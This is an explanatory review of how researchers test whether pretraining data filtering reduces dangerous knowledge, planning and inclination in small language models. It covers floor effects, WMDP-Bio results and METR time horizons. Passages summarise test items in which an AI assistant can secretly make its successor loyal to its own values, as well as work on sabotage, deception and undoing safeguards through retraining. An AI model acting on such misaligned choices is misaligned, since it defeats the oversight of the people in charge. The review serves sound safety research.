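# Testing whether pretraining data changes reduce dangerous agentic capability when small models score near zero

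## Why small models are used for this test, and what a floor effect is

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by processing an enormous amount of it. Most of what a model can do comes from that text, so developers who want a model without some dangerous ability can try removing documents on that subject from the training data before training starts. To test whether this works, researchers train a baseline model on all the data and a filtered model on data without those documents, keeping the design and the amount of text the same. They then give both models the same dangerous task, or a safe imitation of it, and compare the scores.

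Suppose the baseline model completes 40% of the tasks and the filtered model completes 20%. With a hundred tasks per model, luck alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 500 comparisons, so the filter very probably had an effect. Now suppose both models complete 0%. The filter may have done nothing, or it may have removed most of the baseline model's partial ability, which was too weak to complete any task even without the filter. The scores would be the same in either case, so the result shouldn't change the researchers' view of the filter.

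A floor effect occurs when scores lie so close to the lowest possible value that a real difference between two models cannot show. Psychologists have long had the same problem when testing people. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of research on memory loss, describes how a memory test that is too hard pushes scores to the bottom, shrinks the measured variance below its true level and makes comparisons between groups less sensitive.

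Better statistical methods do not reliably correct for floor effects in such data. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated scores with floors and ceilings of varying severity and ran textbook statistical tests on them. Bias and uncertainty generally grew with the severity, but in some cases the tests gave a wrong answer with greater certainty. Equivalence tests, which researchers use to argue that two groups do not differ, were among the methods that gave wrong results. This matters here because 0% against 0% looks like perfect equivalence. Both works recommend finding out beforehand how hard the test is, which in the filtering experiment means running the baseline model on the task before training a filtered one.

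Whether a floor effect undermines the test depends on the baseline model's score. If the baseline model scores 40% and the filtered model scores 0%, the test has detected a reduction, but it gives only a lower limit on the filter's effect because the filtered model could not score below 0%.

### Why the models are small

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, training it to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had little or no training in following instructions. Post-training, which is usually much smaller, then turns the base model into an assistant, for instance by training it on good answers. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) notes that the border between stages is partly a convention, since when there are three stages, the middle one may or may not be called pretraining.

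A few units measure the size of all this. A parameter, or weight, is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training consists of adjusting them. A token is the unit of text that the model processes, often a word or a piece of one; the count of training tokens tells how much text went in. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, and researchers measure the work of training in FLOPs. A common rule of thumb is

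$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of FLOPs for pretraining, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model of 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens needs about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens need a hundred times as many.

Filtering has to happen at the start of this process because nobody can subtract documents from a finished model. Testing it therefore requires training a model that has never seen the filtered documents. Other methods suppress an ability after pretraining, but they are a different safety measure, so testing them would not test filtering. They also appear to be weak. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) collects evidence that users get around trained refusals with cleverly worded requests, and that a little further training brings back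 abilities developers tried to erase.

Adding documents is easier to test than removing them, because documents can be added late in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems affects how a model answers questions about its own conduct, and found that inserting text during the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. A researcher can therefore reuse one expensive pretraining run for several experiments that add text. This usually doesn't work for experiments that remove text, because by the last tenth the model has already processed most of what the filter should have caught.

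So each version of the filter requires a full training run. Ideally, researchers would also repeat each run with different random starting points to measure how much identically trained models differ by chance. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so academic groups work far below that scale, and even there they have to choose between a few larger models and several smaller ones. Tice and colleagues chose several smaller ones, comparing four main versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model at roughly 20,000 hours of processor time per run. They say they preferred covering more data changes to training fewer, more capable models. They still lacked the resources to repeat runs.

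Commercial developers also compare training data on small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes the common practice of training two small models on different text and using their ranking to predict which of two large models would do better. This requires a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that can separate the small models. According to *Signal and Noise*, a benchmark can fail to do this because the models' scores are too close together or because each model's score varies too much during training. A benchmark on the floor, where the models score near zero, is an extreme case of the first problem. It can also look misleadingly reliable, because a score stuck at zero doesn't vary during training.

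Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to give a signal on dangerous capabilities, so they filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in. Their largest baseline model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored well enough on medical questions for the comparison to work, but the smaller baselines they tried were still too near the floor, "too weak to get any signal" on whether filtering was useful.

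### Agents and long tasks

A model can answer a medical question in one reply, but the dangerous tasks considered here require it to act. This takes an agent, which is a model together with a scaffold. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can post-train other models, the scaffold is the software layer that gives the model its tools and manages a loop. At each step, it shows the model the current situation, executes the model's next command, and adds the result to the record. The tools typically let the model read and write files, run commands, search, and keep track of a long session.

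A task is long-horizon when it takes many such rounds and later rounds depend on earlier ones. Evaluators often measure its length by the time a skilled person would need, which may be hours. The usual score is whole-task success, the share of attempts in which the agent completes every part of the task.

Whole-task success is hard on weak models for an arithmetical reason. Imagine a task of 20 steps, all of which the agent must get right, with the same independent chance $p$ of success at each step. Its chance of finishing is $p^{20}$. A strong model with $p = 0.97$ finishes 54% of the time, and if a filter lowers $p$ to 0.95 the figure falls to 36%, which a test of moderate size can pick up. A weak model with $p = 0.70$ finishes 0.08% of the time. Lower its $p$ to 0.60, a much bigger loss at every step, and it finishes 0.004% of the time. With 100 attempts per model, the result would be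 0 against 0 in about 92% of such experiments. Had the filter done nothing, it would still be 0 against 0 in about 85% of them. (Real agents recover from some mistakes and make others in clusters, so this is only a sketch, but the shape is right.)

A model can also score zero because the scaffold cannot read its commands, even though it might have a fair idea of what to do next. Ordinary scaffolds expect a model to follow instructions and write commands in a set format, which base models have not been explicitly trained to do. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that base models placed directly in such scaffolds often produce malformed or unstable runs. They avoided this problem by presenting the task as a log for the model to continue, with the opening steps taken from another model's run.

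Evaluators commonly let the agent try each task several times. The score pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures.

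The two scores can differ widely. Qin and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a base model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. They ran it eight times on each task of SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to fix faults in real software. Its pass@1 was 7.38% and its pass@8 was 24.20%, but it solved no task in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, a 7.38% success rate would have given a pass@8 of about 46%, so the successes must have been concentrated on the easier tasks. Repeated attempts can help with a floor effect by revealing rare successes. But a task with eight failures adds nothing to either score, and if every task is like that, pass@8 is also zero.

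### Chance level, and knowledge without planning

Many researchers avoid the agentic floor by asking multiple-choice questions instead. The floor on these questions is the chance level, the score a model gets by guessing at random, which is 25% with four options. No filter can be expected to push a model's score below that, so the useful range of the test runs from 25% up to the baseline model's score.

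In practice the range can be even narrower. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text and tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about weapons-related biology, written to be harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. The baseline model scored 52.8%, which is about 28 points above the 25% expected from random guessing but only 7 points above always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore also reported scores on the 868 questions left after dropping those that all three larger models had guessed correctly. On these, the baseline model scored 43.2%, so a filter could lower its score by about 18 points before it reached chance.

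That is still a usable range, and the group had planned for one. They kept training until the models reached 50% on the full question set and spent the rest of their computing budget on filtering experiments. But the test measures hazardous knowledge, the ability to answer questions on a dangerous subject. Hazardous planning is the ability to choose a sequence of steps towards a dangerous end, carry them out, and change course when one fails. A model can have the knowledge without the planning ability, much as someone can know the rules of accounting thoroughly and be unable to run an audit. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, and that biological risk may depend on other abilities, including using tools as an agent.

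They also found that the filtered models did well on the questions when given a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search tool might be able to find such passages, so a large drop on a multiple-choice test does not by itself show a large drop in what an agent could do.

### Two kinds of small model

"Small" in this field usually means about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and it covers two kinds of model that behave quite differently. Academic groups train theirs on hundreds of billions of tokens or fewer (550 billion for the *Deep Ignorance* models). Companies train models of similar size on far more text and tune them much more carefully. The 6.9-billion-parameter academic baseline scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio set, while O'Brien and colleagues measured 61.0% for Google's Gemma 3 (about 4 billion parameters) and 72.4% for the instruction-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8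 billion). They attribute the difference to the extra data and tuning.

The contrast looks even sharper for agents. Tice and colleagues write that realistic tests of misbehaviour would need long-context reasoning, tool use and agentic scaffolding, and that their 6.9-billion-parameter models lack these capabilities. Yet Qin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a commercial base model only a little larger, and measured a pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified of 21.9% with one scaffold and 33.0% with another. Both scores are well above the floor and well above the score of the 30-billion-parameter model from the previous Qwen generation, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model will score zero.

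The filtering experiment usually can't be run on one of these commercial models because there is no filtered version to compare it with. Companies that publish a model's weights seldom publish all the text it was trained on, and repeating the training without the dangerous documents would cost far more than an academic training run. Outside researchers therefore cannot change the pretraining data of most small models that can already finish some long tasks.

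## What the data change should reduce, and what past studies measured

Most published experiments on filtering have used models that could not finish long tasks, so researchers have measured something easier instead. Whether the easier measure is a fair substitute depends on what the filter is meant to reduce.

If a filter removes documents about breaking into computer networks, the filtered model may know less and be unable to answer questions about how such attacks work. It may also be less skilled at acting, because some of the removed documents record people trying something, failing and adjusting, and a model not trained on them may be worse at doing the same. Or it may be less inclined to act, attempting attacks less often when it has the chance even though it is as able as before.

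A data intervention can change a model's knowledge, capability or inclination without changing the other two. An agent that lacks a fact may look it up, and a model that readily attempts an attack may lack the skill to carry it out. Researchers sometimes make claims about these effects together. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, suggest that removing papers on how AI systems could deceive or sabotage might make models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it. A low rate of sabotage in a test would not distinguish between these two effects.

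### Knowledge, and the margin above chance

Most of the evidence concerns knowledge. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one with that text removed. They tested both on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which includes WMDP-Bio. At the model size they call medium, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points.

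That is a fall of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the baseline model's score, yet Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction. The difference comes from chance: only the part of a score above the 25% expected from guessing can reflect knowledge. They therefore calculate

$$\text{share of margin kept} = \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{baseline}} - a_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

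where $a$ is accuracy. The filtered model kept about two thirds of the baseline model's margin and lost one third.

Expressing the result as a 33% reduction is right, but the figure is imprecise because even a perfect filter could have lowered the score by only 8.7 points. If the 0.4 on each score is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The researchers also tried several cut-offs for how harmful a document had to look before they removed it, and the 33% comes from one they selected. Choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores tends to overstate the reduction somewhat.

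One of their results suggests that a filter can sort test documents very well and still fail to reduce what a model learns, which is partly why judging a filter requires training models. They compared several classifiers (programs that sort documents into harmful and harmless) on documents that a language model had written for the purpose, and a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect this happened because the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

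They ran no agents and gave no reason for this. They also did not establish how much of the lost knowledge would return after further training the filtered model on harmful text, or after putting the information in its prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tested both in *Deep Ignorance*, starting from a margin about three times as wide. It was wider partly because they added extra scientific text to the last stage of training so that the baseline model would do well on WMDP-Bio. They were mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so they wanted a safeguard that would survive modification.

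Their filter combined a keyword check with an optional classifier review. For the keyword check, they used a language model to extract scientific terms from about 15,000 papers on weapons-related biology, kept 6,178 terms distinctive of the subject, and flagged any document with at least two of them. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strong filter skipped this review and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main 500 billion tokens of training and 9% in the final 50 billion. The weak filter did the same for the main 500 billion tokens but used the classifier on the final 50 billion, which cut removals there to 5%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so other text replaced the removed documents.

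On labelled documents, the keyword check caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only about half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even so, scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, hardly differed between models. The baseline model scored 44.9%, compared with 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one.

Measuring the loss of hazardous knowledge was harder because of the guessing described in the previous section. O'Brien and colleagues used the robust subset, the 868 questions left after dropping the guessable ones, and also a cloze format, which never shows the model the options together, so it can't compare them and rule some out. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. They dropped questions that make no sense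 in this form, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers.

The table gives the scores, together with the share of the margin kept under Chen and colleagues' formula. Chance is 25% in every row.

| WMDP-Bio questions | Baseline model | Strong filter | Weak filter | Margin kept (strong / weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273, multiple choice | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 54% / 58% |
| Robust subset, 868, multiple choice | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 53% / 49% |
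| Cloze, 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | none / 16% |

So the same filtered models lost about half of their measurable knowledge on multiple choice and nearly all of it on cloze. The cloze result is probably a better measure of recall, since a model can do fairly well on multiple choice by elimination. But the baseline model scored only 11 points above chance on cloze, so the test could easily miss a small amount of remaining knowledge. Any single percentage for how much knowledge a filter removed should be reported with the question format.

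Leaving out the guessable questions also hides the filters' larger effect on them. On those 405 questions, the strong filter lowered the score by 24 points and the weak filter by 17, while each lowered it by about 9 points on the robust subset. Guessing well from the options seems to require some knowledge of biology, and the filtered models had less of it.

A filtered model might also score lower because the filter removed practice at answering multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline model and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, screened for hazardous terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed the same. An agentic comparison needs a similar check, because a filter on hacking text could easily remove ordinary examples of command-line work, and the filtered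 agent would then fail for reasons unrelated to dangerous knowledge.

The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the expert-selected papers behind WMDP-Bio for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the baseline model. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text, was much easier to undo. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough, and that training had no such effect on the filtered models. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while a model with circuit breaking still had it.

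O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering makes it harder to teach a model the subject. They expect that enough good data would still teach it, and they hope that most attackers would struggle to get such data. They cite a figure of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP questions and papers, and a truly dangerous dataset might cost more.

The group skipped instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, because answering single questions doesn't require a model that can chat or act as an agent. Anyone who wants to run these models as agents would first have to give each one the same instruction tuning.

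### When the model can look things up

The most important result for agents comes from O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model then took the test twice, once with the abstract in its prompt and once without.

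The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and slightly below the baseline model with it. The filter had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them almost intact. O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book condition to a search tool that always returns the right passage. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model impaired its use of the abstract, but further training on hazardous text undid that protection. None of the combinations of defences tested withstood such training and the open-book prompt together.

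A simple calculation shows why a drop in knowledge need not carry over to an agent with search. Suppose that each step of a task needs one piece of specialist information. Let $k$ be the chance that the model already knows it, and $s$ the chance that the model finds it and uses it correctly when it doesn't. The chance of getting past the step is then

$$k + (1-k)s$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.6 for the baseline model and 0.2 for the filtered one. Without a search tool, they pass the step 60% and 20% of the time, a gap of 40 points. With a strong agent's search, say $s = 0.8$, they pass it 92% and 84% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 8 points.

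For a task with one such step, the filter now makes almost no difference. But if the task has 20 such steps in a row, the baseline agent finishes 19% of the time and the filtered agent 3%. Search narrows the gap at each step and a long task widens it again, so we can't tell from a knowledge test score even roughly how much two agents will differ. The difference depends on how many steps need the missing knowledge and how easily the agent can find it.

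The calculation also suggests a bias in tests on small models. A small model is likely to be poor at searching. With $s = 0.2$ the two models pass the step 68% and 36% of the time, so the filter still looks very effective. The same filter applied to a model that searches well would achieve much less per step. (The sketch gives both models the same $s$. A filtered model that has never met the vocabulary of a subject may also search for it badly, which would help the filter. The open-book test cannot measure this, because the researchers supplied the right passage.)

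### Inclination

Tice and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested models of the same size but instead measured how often they pick a misaligned action, meaning one that serves the system's own ends against the wishes of the people in charge. Each of the 4,174 test items describes a situation to an AI assistant and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one item, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values.

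The baseline model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. A model whose training data also included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well picked it 9% of the time. A model trained with most discussion of AI filtered out, and nothing added, picked it 31% of the time. The reduction from adding documents persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline model.

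The baseline model's score of 45% is close to the 50% that picking at random would give. Always picking the first option would also give 50%, because the researchers presented each item in both orders. That model may therefore have had no real preference between the two actions. The 9% score can't be explained that way, because a model has to tell the two actions apart to avoid one of them so consistently.

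A more serious worry is that the 9% may reflect memorised answers, because the researchers generated the added documents from the test items themselves, roughly 2,800 for each. Anticipating this, they held back 1,503 items drawn from textbooks, for which they generated no documents. On those items the rate fell from 40% to 6%, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The model might still have learned only to prefer whichever option sounds more responsible.

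These scores have no floor problem, because a model can choose between two descriptions of a dangerous act without being able to carry it out. For the same reason, the scores do not measure skill. Tice and colleagues say that their metrics "reflect propensities rather than execution". They also could not test behaviour such as sabotage, because they chose to use several less capable models that could not have carried it out.

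Filtering may also work less well on a model's inclinations than on its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can remove, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts and can arise from almost anything. They examined two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one trained without toxic and harmful text. Compared with the unfiltered model, the filtered one was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it complied more easily when given a prompt full of examples. Tice and colleagues found that filtering alone helped, but much less than adding documents.

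A model may not act on an inclination it expresses in its answers. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules even when it costs them money. They then trained the models on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, their largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In chat, however, both versions of the model recalled the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so a questionnaire would have missed the change.

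Their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed no effect from the documents at any amount they tried, and they left it out of the main comparison. Effects appeared in models with 12 billion parameters or more. Someone who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that the documents did nothing.

### Are questions and answers enough?

WMDP-Bio is a proxy benchmark, an easier or safer test that stands in for the dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues defend multiple-choice questions because they are standardised, they scale to many models, and base models can answer them. The questions also avoid the problem that small models score near zero on agentic tasks.

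A model that doesn't know how to do something dangerous is unlikely to help anyone do it, even if it never refuses. This argument is most persuasive when a person does the work and uses the model as an adviser. O'Brien and colleagues add that if the missing information is easy to find by searching, the person could have found it without the model, so the open-book result may matter less than it seems.

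That reply works when the model only advises a person, but an autonomous agent does the searching, the reading and the work itself, so it makes no difference that a person could have searched too. Rathi and Radford, who filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, concede the related point that, for information with both good and bad uses, developers really care about the behaviour that reaches the user, while pretraining filters act on the underlying capability.

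*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds two open questions that a quiz on the removed subject cannot answer. One is whether a model can develop a dangerous capability from harmless text that passed the filter. The other is whether filtering can work at all where dangerous and useful abilities are closely intertwined, as with attacking and defending computer systems. Much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which a model can still learn if the filter keeps ordinary programming text.

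The disagreement comes down to how much an agent's success depends on facts that are in the removed documents and hard to find elsewhere. Success may depend heavily on such facts for some work in biology, but it may depend on them very little for a cyber task that mostly takes patience and competent programming. Question-and-answer tests are therefore more useful for identifying a bad filter than for confirming a good one. If a filter barely lowers a model's scores on questions about the filtered subject, there is little reason to expect a large effect on agents, but even if the scores fall to chance, the effect on agents could be large or small.

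### The nearest agentic tests

Several 2026 studies include parts of the direct test, in which researchers would run both the baseline and filtered models as agents.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a matched comparison with agentic tests. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished model from Meta, on records of tool use that included harmful actions. They trained another copy on matching records from which a second model had removed those actions, then tested the copies for agentic misalignment and scheming. But the filtering applied only to this late training, so every copy had the same pretraining. The agentic tests also measured inclination rather than capability, which the researchers measured with MMLU.

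The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of agentic hacking skill on Beam, a model whose developers had excluded material such as malware source code from its training data. The test consists of 50 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Beam's score alone cannot show the filter's effect, because that requires a comparison with a model trained the same way on unfiltered data. Beam was also trained to refuse cyber requests, which could lower its score independently of the filter.

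Models of biological sequences have raised the same difficulty. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points to Evo 2, a model trained without certain viral genomes. Other researchers showed that training it on the missing genomes improved some of its dual-use capabilities, but nobody knows how well it would have done with no filter in the first place. The protein researchers therefore pretrained models of several sizes at several levels of filtering. (They also mention a relative of filtering that confines dangerous knowledge to a few parameters, which developers can then delete.)

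Besides comparing scores, they calculated how much compute further training needed to restore the lost capability. This measure may also be useful for agents, although their models are not agents, because two models that both score zero on a task can in principle differ in how much training each needs before it starts to succeed.

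## Placing small models on the task-length scale

A filtering experiment needs tasks that the baseline model completes at least sometimes, so researchers have to know roughly what length of task a small model can manage. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy, introduced the measure in 2025 and has used it to track leading models since.

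### How METR calculates a horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first timed professionals who had, on average, about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, but used their own estimates for 21 tasks. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because people often failed more than half of their attempts at those tasks.

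The researchers then ran each agent about eight times on each task (METR now uses six runs) and scored each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For the others, they set a threshold to match human performance, such as the average score people reached in about eight hours. An agent that gets most of the way to the threshold therefore counts the same as one that does nothing, which penalizes weak models.

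Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted parameters. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p = \sigma(0) = 0.5$, so $h$ is the time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar tasks, so that no group dominates.

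The curve gives a rough idea of which tasks are worth running. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about one-fifth as long as those it completes half the time, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. With that slope, a model with a horizon of two minutes should complete 20% of ten-minute tasks, 5% of one-hour tasks and 0.9% of eight-hour tasks. Few experiments would detect a filter that halved the model's success rate on the eight-hour tasks.

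Length alone is not a good enough guide for choosing tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who picked tasks to match the baseline model's horizon could still find that the model never completes many of them.

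Kwa and colleagues also trust the trend across models more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models, so an easier or harder selection of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. This matters less in a filtering experiment, because both models are tested on the same tasks and much of that error cancels in the comparison.

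### The task sets, and why METR added one-second tasks

The 170 tasks come from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Answer one question or fill in one blank |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning work through a command line |
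| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended machine learning research |

An HCAST task might be to find a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person 9 minutes, or to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, which takes 56 minutes. SWAA tasks involve no tools. One of them is to pick out the shell script from four file names.

METR at first used only HCAST and RE-Bench, which limited it to models released from 2023 onwards, and its estimate of the trend was very uncertain. Older models would have extended the trend backwards, but they scored at or near zero. GPT-3 completed no tasks in either suite, and GPT-3.5 completed 1% of HCAST and none of RE-Bench. (OpenAI had withdrawn the original versions of both models, so METR ran the closest ones still available.) METR could estimate time horizons for these models only after it wrote SWAA, which reduced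 the length of the shortest task from about a minute to under two seconds.

METR ran into the same problem as someone testing a filter on a small model, and solved it by adding much easier tasks. These tasks let METR draw a trend over six years, but they work much less well for detecting a change in the ability to plan, as the oldest model on the chart shows.

### GPT-2's two-second horizon

That model is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues give it a horizon of about 2 seconds. METR's latest measurement for a leading model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is at least 16 hours, nearly 30,000 times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the scale now has problems measuring very long horizons as well as very short ones.

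The 2-second figure comes almost entirely from SWAA, where GPT-2 scored 40%. GPT-2 could not process enough text at once to work with METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task without running it. They argue this is fair because GPT-3, a far more capable model, scored zero when they did run it. They also report that leaving out the assumed zeros has a negligible effect on their results.

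Assuming a score of zero is reasonable when measuring a long-run trend, since hardly anyone would expect GPT-2 to complete an hour of software work. It would be useless in a filtering experiment, because the filtered and unfiltered models would both receive the same zero.

The scale is also weak at this end because some SWAA questions have four options and METR's formula does not correct for guessing. A model that knows a third of the answers to these questions and guesses the rest will score 50%. Kwa and colleagues note that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not change their overall findings. But these are the models on METR's scale that most resemble small academic models, which score only slightly above chance on such questions, as they do on the multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge.

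A more basic problem is that a one-step question doesn't require a plan. The scores of three successive OpenAI models show how little one-step and longer tasks have to do with each other:

| Model | SWAA (one step) | HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 98% | 23% |

From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the score on the one-step SWAA tasks rose by 30 points, while scores on longer tasks barely changed. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores on longer tasks rose and the SWAA score barely changed. Judged by SWAA scores alone, the first change would have looked large and the second trivial. One-step scores could similarly hide the damage a filter did to a model's planning, and they could make a filter that removed some simple facts about files and commands look far more important than it was.

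Kwa and colleagues' review of failed runs suggests that longer tasks also test whether a model can recover from its mistakes. They read 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of them the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 8 it gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it. Among 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model, only 2 involved repeating a failed action. Learning to recover from mistakes seems to have been a large part of the progress on long tasks, and a question that ends with the model's first answer doesn't test that ability.

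So a 2-second horizon does not show that GPT-2 has a small amount of planning ability. If GPT-2 followed the curve with the slope used above, it would complete an hour-long task about once in 640 attempts. No GPT-2 run supports that number, which comes from extending a curve fitted to questions about file names and arithmetic to a completely different kind of work.

GPT-3's score of zero also needs careful interpretation, even though METR measured it. The model often failed to write commands in the format that the scaffold required, even after a reminder. Some of its failures may therefore have come from the formatting problem that Qin and colleagues found in base models. GPT-3 probably couldn't have done much HCAST work in any format, but a stronger base model might score higher in a format it could follow.

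### The gap where small models may fall

A small model released in 2025 or 2026 is much more capable than GPT-2, and its horizon could well lie between 15 seconds and a few minutes. METR's original task set has the fewest tasks in this range. Most HCAST tasks take people longer than 4 minutes, and SWAA concentrates on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds. METR says this gap limits its ability to measure horizons in between. For a model in that range, the fitted horizon would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

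METR's tracker is little help in placing a small model because it covers public frontier models, giving priority to those that matter for assessing autonomy risks. METR lists no model as having fewer than 10 billion parameters, although it gives no sizes for the Qwen models it added in June 2025.

Estimating a small model's horizon from its score on another benchmark may be inaccurate. Qin and colleagues measured such a score for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on SWE-bench Verified, which comes with estimates of how long each task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues tried this conversion on larger models, and it was least accurate for the weakest ones, where it was off by a factor of nearly eight. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, the figures were 39 and 51 minutes.

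Much of this comes from how the human times were measured. The people who labelled SWE-bench Verified estimated how long an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. When METR had contractors without that preparation try four of the tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, the tasks took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. A horizon depends on the set of tasks and the people timed on them. Until someone runs a small model on METR's tasks, or on a set with comparable timings, any figure for its horizon is a guess.

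### Cyber horizons

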